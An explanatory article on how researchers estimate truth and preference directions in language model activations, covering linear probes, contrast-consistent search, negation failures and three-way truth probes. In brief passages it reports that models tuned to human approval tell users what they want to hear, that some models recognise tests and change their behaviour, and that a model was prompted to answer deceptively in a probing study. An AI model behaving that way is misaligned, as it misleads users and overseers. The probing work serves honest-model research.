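# Language model beliefs and preferences as directions and fields in activation space

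## Beliefs, preferences and activation space

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. People who use one soon start saying that it has beliefs and preferences. Several groups of researchers think that something inside the network corresponds to these words, and that it takes the form of a direction, a point or a whole function in activation space, the space of numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Critics often accept the researchers' measurements but doubt that they measure beliefs or preferences, because a number that tracks truth in an experiment may instead be tracking plausibility, approval or the likely next word.

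### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains the design using the prompt "New Orleans is in".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here each word can count as one token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers at "Orleans" come to reflect "New" as well, and the numbers at "in" come to reflect all four words. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each token separately.

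Neither operation replaces what was there. Each one adds to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the layer receives and $h'_\ell$ is the same thing after attention has made its addition. The running total is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which means that something layer 5 wrote can still be sitting in the stream at layer 30, whether or not any layer in between made use of it.

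After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token, "in", to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Since the prediction depends only on the numbers at the final token, any relevant information has to reach that position.

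### Points, directions and probes

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In a large model the list has thousands of entries. These entries can serve as coordinates, which makes the activation a point in a space with one dimension per entry, called activation space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how researchers use activations. Suppose a tiny model's activation is (3, 1) at the end of "Paris is in France" and (1, 1) at the end of "Paris is in Japan". A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation $x$ by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to give the score $w \cdot x + b$. With weights $w$ = (2, 1) and constant $b$ = −4, the France sentence scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 4 = 3, and the Japan sentence scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 4 = −1. If positive scores count as "true",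 the probe classifies both sentences correctly. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.27.

The weights also define a direction. Moving the Japan point along $w$, to (1.8, 1.4), raises its score from −1 to 1, so the probe now classifies it as true. Moving it at right angles to $w$, say to (0, 3), leaves the score at −1. A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's component along $w$, so in a real model it is unaffected by almost everything else in the activation.

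To train a probe, researchers run many labelled statements through the model, save the activations, and use a standard fitting procedure to find the $w$ and $b$ that reproduce the labels with the least error. Then they test the probe on statements not used in the fitting. A probe can also predict a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no label. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) fits a probe to scores for how strongly a model favours each of 4,000 tasks, and the output of $w \cdot x + b$ is itself the estimated score.

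High probe accuracy can mislead. A flexible enough probe can fit meaningless labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its results with those on control tasks, where the experimenter assigns labels at random. A probe can also combine features the model represents into one it doesn't. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for red things and another for triangles. A probe along the sum of the two directions scores red triangles highest, which looks like evidence of a "red triangle" feature even though the model has only the two separate features.

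### The linear representation hypothesis

One reason to expect directions comes from word embeddings. In 2013 researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in the embeddings of the time was roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". Another reason is that directions take little computation to use, since a later layer can recover a feature by projecting onto its direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises these observations to say that a model stores a concept as a direction. An activation is then roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

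The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers two claims. The reading claim is that a linear probe can recover a concept from a model's activations. The steering claim is that adding the concept's vector to the activations while the model is running changes the output to match. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call these the formation and the use of a representation, and criticize the literature for often conflating them. An earlier proof unifies the two mathematically, but it covers only a model's last layer, and experimenters usually get their best results in the middle layers.

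Reading and steering a feature can require different vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to its activation when the feature is present, from the probe vector that recovers the feature. They use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), a probe that measures "cat" without interference from "happy" needs the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for a cat text and 0 for a happy one. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would be a poor way to make a text more about cats, because it adds two units of "cat" and subtracts one unit of "happy".

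Garg and colleagues prove that a layer needs more neurons if linear probes must be able to recover every feature. If at most $k$ of a model's features are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with $k^2$ for linear probes, but only roughly with $k$ if any decoding method is allowed. Even with linear probes, a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear, appears to be false, because some models represent the days of the week around a circle. No experiment could refute the weak version, that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They cite a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent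 accurate, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99 percent. The information was in the activations, but in terms the experimenters had not thought of. Researchers looking for "truth" or "preference" could miss information in the same way.

### Belief and preference in decision theory

In decision theory, the formal study of choice, a belief is a degree of probability, also called a credence, and a utility is a number for how good an outcome would be. Together they explain what an agent does. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

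$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(a, s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the credence that the world is in state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in that state.

Suppose someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has utility 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 10 if the day stays dry and −5 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and the person carries the umbrella. If their credence in rain were 0.2, leaving it at home would have an expected utility of 7, and they would leave it. They would also leave it at the original credence if they did not mind getting wet, with a utility of 0 in place of −5. An observer who sees only that someone left the umbrella at home can't tell which of these explanations is right. A rich and consistent pattern of choices reveals much more, and a series of theorems from Frank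 Ramsey onwards shows how to reconstruct credences and utilities from preferences alone.

None of this requires feelings or consciousness, which is part of its appeal to people who study machines. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a similar division for the agents whose writing a language model imitates. It treats a belief as a probability distribution over states of the world and a desire as a weighting of possible future states.

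### Why look inside

The obvious way to learn a person's credence is to ask them, and to pay them in a way that rewards honesty. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents from saying so and only 70 cents from claiming certainty. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the money and may have no use for it.

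Asking a model questions without paying it also has problems. Developers train a model to predict text and then usually adjust it towards answers that human raters like, which also makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. The wording of a prompt matters too. Andreas gave an older model, a version of GPT-3, a story about a character called Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model continued it with a prediction that both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first. Each answer fits its character, and it isn't obvious that either is the model's own. Barez and colleagues also give evidence that some models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

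A model's report can also be correct and still have little bearing on what the model does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had a model navigate a small grid with walls. They describe three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but moved that way anyway. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

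Studying a model does have one large advantage over studying a brain. A researcher with the model's weights can inspect every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input from the same starting state. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that models offer too little behaviour to study, but this argument has weakened now that models act as agents and produce long records of their choices. Internal evidence also isn't always more useful than behaviour. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study in which tools that translate activations into words were no better than the plain transcript for predicting what a model would do in altered situations.

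### Three kinds of object

Someone who has lost their keys might have a certain confidence in the statement "the keys are in my coat". That confidence is one number, and the matching object in a model is a single direction in activation space. Projecting an activation onto this direction gives a score for how true a statement looks, or how attractive a task is. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues add the condition that the score must be evaluative. A model could represent an ice cream as cold or as good, and only "good" would bear on what it prefers.

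Suppose the keys must be in the coat, the desk or the car, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because these probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one location. Evidence moves the point. If the coat is empty, the probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and found a linear map from its 64-number activations onto such a triangle. The mapped points were close to the probabilities that an ideal observer of the same sequence would assign to the hidden states.

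The keys might instead be somewhere in a park. A belief about where they are is then a function over the whole park that gives each spot a probability, higher near the bench and lower by the pond. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call such a feature a feature field and extend linear probing to recover it. Preferences can take the same form, for example as a value for each place where an agent might end up.

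These objects overlap mathematically, since three probabilities are already a function over three places. They differ in how much structure a researcher has to assume before measuring anything, which is least for the single number and most for the park.

### Decodable and used

Recovering any of these objects from activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream retains information that the model no longer uses, and a probe will detect it as readily as anything else. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had just given a wrong answer, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct one 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations encode which category a thing belongs to, and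 whether the directions involved control the words that the model produces. One of the four models, Qwen3 14B, often did reasonably well on encoding but badly on control.

The same gap appears in a probe for truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues prompted the model Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and decomposed a truth probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of candidate features. Only about one in eight of the features most closely aligned with the probe was also among those to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. In repeats with different random seeds, the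 difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, 10.5 against 5.9 percent, but the shared features flipped more answers each time.

Interventions like these are the natural remedy, but their results can be ambiguous. Removing a feature may change nothing because the model holds a second copy elsewhere, and adding a vector may change the output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own.

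A model could also use a piece of information without using it as a belief. On 800 statements, the removals by Tiwari and colleagues changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only 4 times, with no gain in accuracy. They interpret this as the loss of a signal favouring "True". A bias towards one output word would look much the same. This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence and uniformity, as well as use, before they call a representation belief-like.

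It can also be unclear whose belief a model's activations represent. Andreas trained a small network, of an older type than the transformer, on 10,000 documents by imaginary authors. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy, and setting the network's starting state to the average for one type made it write that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. The network still contradicted itself from one document to the next, and Andreas concludes that a model trained this way holds no beliefs as a whole, only those of whichever author it is imitating.

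## How a truth direction is estimated

To estimate a truth direction, researchers collect true and false statements, record one of the model's activations for each, and look for the direction that best separates the two groups. The direction they find depends on which statements they use, where in the model they read the activations, how they fit the direction, and who decides what counts as true.

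### Statements, tokens and layers

Most training sets consist of short sentences that anyone can check. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the earliest truth probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, roughly half of them false. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes examples from this set, such as the true statement "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" and the false statement "The hyena has a freshwater habitat."

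Each statement produces one activation per token and layer, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. Most choose the end of the sentence, where the activation can reflect everything before it. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the full stop and the word before it and found little difference. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the model may not carry the information all the way to the end. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false at "Latvia". Their method therefore considers every token and learns which ones matter.

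To choose a layer, researchers often compute the ratio

$$R = \frac{\lVert\mu_T - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_F - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}_T + \mathrm{Var}_F}$$

The numerator measures how far the average true activation $\mu_T$ and the average false activation $\mu_F$ lie from the overall average $\mu$, and the denominator measures how much the activations vary within each group. The ratio is high when true and false activations form two tight clusters that are far apart. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratio peaked at layer 12 in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. In the older Llama-2-7B, only statements about Spanish–English translation produced a clear peak. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) computed the ratio for nine sets of statements and found that the peak layer varied between sets. A direction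 estimated at one layer can therefore be poor at separating true from false statements at other layers.

### Difference of means

The simplest method averages the activations of true statements and of false statements, then subtracts the false average from the true one. For example, if two true statements have the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0), the averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the truth direction is (2, 1). The boundary between true and false passes through the midpoint of the averages, (1.5, 1).

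Suppose a new statement has the activation (3, 0). Subtracting the midpoint gives (1.5, −1), and the score along the direction is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = +2, so the probe classifies the statement as true. This is the same probe, with weights (2, 1) and constant −4, that separated the France and Japan sentences in the previous section.

Activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, whether or not the statement is true. A common refinement corrects for this by multiplying the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of the noisy dimensions. In the example, the spread is equal in both dimensions, so the correction would not change the direction.

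Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced this kind of truth probe in 2023. According to Poulis and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark showed that truth directions carried over from one topic to another and to sentences with a different structure, but only for factual statements and at selected layers. They also found that adding the direction to a model's activations could make the model treat false statements as true.

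### Logistic regression

The difference of means uses only two averages, while logistic regression finds the weights $w$ that make the labels of all the statements most probable. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the training set's average activation $\mu$ from each activation $h$. The logistic function then converts the score $w \cdot (h-\mu)$ into a probability $p$ that the statement is true, and the fitted $w$ is the truth direction.

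The penalty is $-\ln p$ for a true statement and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a false one. Fitting adjusts $w$ in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

With $w$ = (2, 1) in the example above, the true statement at (2, 1) has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, for a penalty of 0.31. The false statement at (0, 1) has a score of −3 and a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of 0.05. Statements near the boundary therefore have the most influence on the result. If a direction separates the two groups perfectly, making $w$ longer always reduces the penalty, so Poulis and colleagues add a second penalty for long vectors.

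Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. The boundary such a network draws between true and false statements can curve, so it doesn't define a single direction. They trained the probes on activations from OPT 6.7b, a Facebook model, and tested each one on a topic left out of its training data, to see whether it detected truth in general or something specific to topics such as animals or cities.

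Researchers evaluate a probe by its accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

### Contrast-consistent search

Both methods need someone to label the statements as true or false. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

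The researcher starts by writing contrast pairs, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", or a single claim followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". The model processes both members of each pair. The researcher then normalises the two groups of activations separately, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise the presence of "not" would be the easiest difference to find. Finally, a fitting procedure looks for a probe that assigns the two members scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ between 0 and 1 with the lowest average loss:

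$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.9 and "No" a score of 0.2. The first term of the loss penalises inconsistency. The scores add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss. The second term penalises low confidence by adding the square of the lower score, 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that gave every sentence 0.5 would have no loss without the second term, which raises its loss to 0.25. To get one score for the claim, researchers average the score for "Yes" with 1 minus the score for "No", which here gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

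The scores are not credences, because the fitting procedure favours extreme scores however unsure the model is. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true", and someone has to decide that afterwards. Reversing a probe with accuracy below 50 percent brings it above 50 percent, so the lowest possible accuracy for CCS is 50 percent.

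Burns and colleagues reported that CCS was often more than 80 percent accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers to the same questions. This raised the hope that CCS could reveal cases where a model represents a statement as true but answers that it is false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the results varied a lot between models. UnifiedQA, which has a separate network for reading its input, reached 84.8 percent. GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design that chatbots now use, reached 62.1 percent.

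### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both Azaria and Mitchell's probe and CCS on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They first repeated the test on new topics, adding 10,000 statements about capital cities. Across layers 52, 56 and 60, accuracy was about 97 percent for capitals, 87 to 88 for cities, 81 to 83 for scientific facts, 78 to 83 for inventions, 72 to 77 for companies, 69 to 79 for elements and 72 to 73 for animals. Each figure is for the best of ten probes, so it somewhat overstates a typical probe's accuracy.

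They then tested probes on negated statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun", which is true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is false. One set of probes was trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. A second set was also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about one other topic. The table shows accuracy in percent.

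| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
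| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Five of the six accuracy scores for probes trained without negated statements were below 50 percent. Random errors would have put them near 50, so the probes must have been tracking something that often stays the same when "not" is added to a sentence, such as whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. Training on negated statements from another topic helped only a little.

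CCS did worse. Its probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. The probes had learned to detect negation, and at layers 56 and 60 their average score was at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones, although about half the sentences in each group were true. The normalisation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation might do so. Their pairs were also simpler than most of the pairs Burns and colleagues had used, some of which contained whole film reviews.

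### Other properties that fit the data

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that neither method would be safe even if it passed the negation test. A probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they can establish. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about morality, economics or Caesar's motives. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides almost perfectly with other properties, such as being widely believed, appearing in a textbook or being easy to confirm with a quick search, and the probe may learn one of those instead. Similarly, an image classifier trained on pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand can learn to recognise grass, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. Adding pictures of cows on beaches would fix the classifier. The equivalent fix for the probe would be to add true statements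 that nobody believes, but nobody can label those.

A probe's output can also be accurate without being what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them to buy stocks.

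CCS avoids the problem of labelling, but its consistency condition is too easy to satisfy. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1$$

If the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed is 0.7, then the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.3. A probe that gave these scores to the two members of a pair would be perfectly consistent without measuring truth. This example is a little artificial, because the probe would have to measure one property on the affirmative sentence and another on the negated one. A probe that tracked one person's opinions would measure the same property on both. If those opinions were firm and consistent, the person would accept exactly one member of every pair, so the probe would have almost no loss even if the person were wrong about everything.

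### Why negation reverses a probe

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a geometric explanation for the failures on negated statements. As Poulis and colleagues describe it, activations contain a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not", and a polarity-dependent direction, along which the true and false sides swap for negated statements.

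A small example shows how a probe can then fall below chance. Suppose the first coordinate is general truth and the second is the polarity-dependent signal, which is twice as strong. A true affirmative statement lies at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2). A true negated statement lies at (1, −2) and a false one at (−1, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4). It scores the true negated statement 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one +6, so it gets both wrong. Training on both kinds of statement would find the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

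Poulis and colleagues measured the two signals across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always scored false sentences as truer than true ones. At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers the general direction became dominant and the probes worked well on negated sentences, so the pair of directions seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

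But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, all near the end of the model, where this account would predict success. Bao and colleagues suggest that the probes failed because of the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the stronger models.

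Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and their stronger models were mostly newer as well as larger. Still, the trend suggests that negation is less of a problem for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones they tested. Bao and colleagues also showed that a probe does not create the direction by itself. On animal statements, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a copy whose weights were random.

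In the same model, probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" for three of the topics. They also worked on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and on trivia questions. The probes did almost equally well whether the worked examples earlier in the prompt were right or wrong, which suggests that the probes detect the truth of the final answer rather than of the whole text.

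Bao and colleagues then used the probe to filter sampled answers to trivia questions, of which 55 percent were correct. They kept the 80 percent that the probe classified as true, and 64 percent of those were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the discarded answers were wrong and that the probe rarely discarded a correct one. But it kept nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

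Another reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is to train on more varied data, so that fewer rival properties fit all of it. Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single task didn't generalise to other tasks, and that training on more than 40 datasets improved generalisation. Varied data can rule out properties that match the truth labels by accident, such as a particular sentence form, but not a property that matches them on everything people can label. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

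### True, false and neither

A probe with two classes has to put every statement into one of them, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted a probe that could recognise such cases. They wrote statements about real and invented cities, medicines and words. They used the label "neither" for statements about the invented ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model can have learned anything about them. They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

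The sAwMIL method trains three probes, which separate true sentences, false sentences and sentences that are neither from all the others. Each probe treats a sentence as a bag of activations, one per token, of which only a few carry the signal. For the probe for true sentences, a first round of fitting finds the tokens that best distinguish them from the rest. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens that belong to the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "Riga is in Latvia". It relabels all other tokens as negative and fits an ordinary linear probe to the result. The last step converts the three probes' scores into probabilities.

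The method then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a score into a set of possible labels. With the usual setting, the set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also allowed "neither" as a result for two-class probes, and used it when the set for a statement contained both "true" and "false" or was empty.

This barely helped the difference-of-means probe. In an earlier version of the paper, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report results for word definitions in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. The difference-of-means probe recognised only 7 percent of the invented statements as "neither", classifying 62 percent as false and 31 percent as true. sAwMIL recognised 98 percent, but it was trained on invented statements and the difference-of-means probe was not. The "neither" probe may also be detecting unfamiliar words. It sometimes responded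 to an invented name before the sentence had made any claim, and it often worked in early layers where the other two probes did poorly. A harder test would use real but obscure facts.

The earlier version also gives evidence that varied training data helps. Its scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is chance. Probes trained on city locations scored 0.96 on other city statements, but only 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on definitions. Probes trained on definitions, which cover many more subjects, scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines.

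Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line, because the directions for "true" and "false" were not exactly opposite. Part of this mismatch could come from the method. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. But the difference of means between true statements and all the rest is (1.5, −0.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine of the angle between these directions is −0.8, instead of the −1 that exact opposites would give, because both also point away from the invented statements.

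Their evidence that the directions affect the model's output is stronger. Moving activations along sAwMIL's direction for "true" changed the probability of a correct ending more than the probability of a random one, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference of means. Bürger and colleagues' method had an effect of 0.41, although it was much worse at classifying statements.

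### Consistency between harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) test whether CCS scores remain coherent when a statement changes into its opposite, rather than trying to improve the method's accuracy. Each pair contrasts a harmful statement with a safe one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four scores per pair.

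From these scores they compute a contradiction index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No})$$

If the safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one scores 0.14 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If both statements score above 0.85 with "Yes", the index exceeds 0.7. A second measure, polar consistency, compares agreement with the safe statement to disagreement with the harmful one. It is negative if the preferred statement changes between the "Yes" and "No" versions.

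They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters on 622 pairs of mixed form and 625 pairs that differed by a negation. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28 percent of the layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 percent accuracy, compared with 1.6 percent of the layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between the two kinds of genuine pair was 0.07.

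This is better evidence than Levinstein and Herrmann had, because a probe can't succeed here by detecting the word "not". In the negation set, 53 percent of the harmful statements and 48 percent of the safe ones contained it, so a probe that detected only negation would be about 53 percent accurate. But the probes separate harmful statements from safe ones, and that distinction is closer to what people approve of than to what is true. CCS finds whatever contrast the pairs share, and the researchers chose pairs that differ in harmfulness.

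### Statements that take more computation

Poulis and colleagues wrote several types of statements, each requiring more steps than the last, and trained a probe on each type. The simplest statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", only require the model to recall a fact. The table shows how much of the variance in activations lies along the truth direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

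| What the model has to check | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% |
| Two such counts over six cities | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% |

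A small share doesn't by itself make a probe fail. True and false sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, still separated well at this layer. With two or three operations, they were increasingly mixed. Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for recalled facts, and much later for arithmetic.

Probes trained on easy statements did not work well on hard ones. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting statements about five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so some information about truth was present, but in a different direction. Performance dropped as soon as the list contained three cities. With two, the model can check each city separately and doesn't have to count. In arithmetic, probes trained on statements with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on statements with three. Poulis and colleagues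 also found the limit on counting in the other three models they tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the models could tell true from false here. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't work out in a single pass whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, a probe can't find the answer in its activations. Stronger models can do more in a single pass, and many now write out intermediate steps first, so their truth directions may weaken only on much harder statements. The harder statements were also longer, and length alone might weaken a probe.

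Even for simple facts, the direction depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without these additions. The "Answer" cue seemed to matter most, because the question alone left the direction nearly unchanged. With both in place, probes trained on arithmetic worked better on recalled facts, and those trained on two-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96. A truth direction can also change during a conversation, a problem covered in a later section.

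### What the labels assume

To train a truth probe, most researchers label statements as true or false using an atlas, a database or their own knowledge. The fitting procedure then finds the direction that best separates the statements labeled true from those labeled false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that these labels may not match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may not represent it as false.

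Alternatively, researchers can ask the model about each statement and use its answers as labels. In the earlier example, the true statements were at (2, 1) and (3, 2) and the false ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the model answers that the statement at (0, 1) is true, matching a popular misconception. The average for "true" becomes (1.67, 1.33), the average for "false" becomes (1, 0), and the direction turns by about 37 degrees, from (2, 1) to (0.67, 1.33). The score of the new statement at (3, 0) falls from +2 to +0.22.

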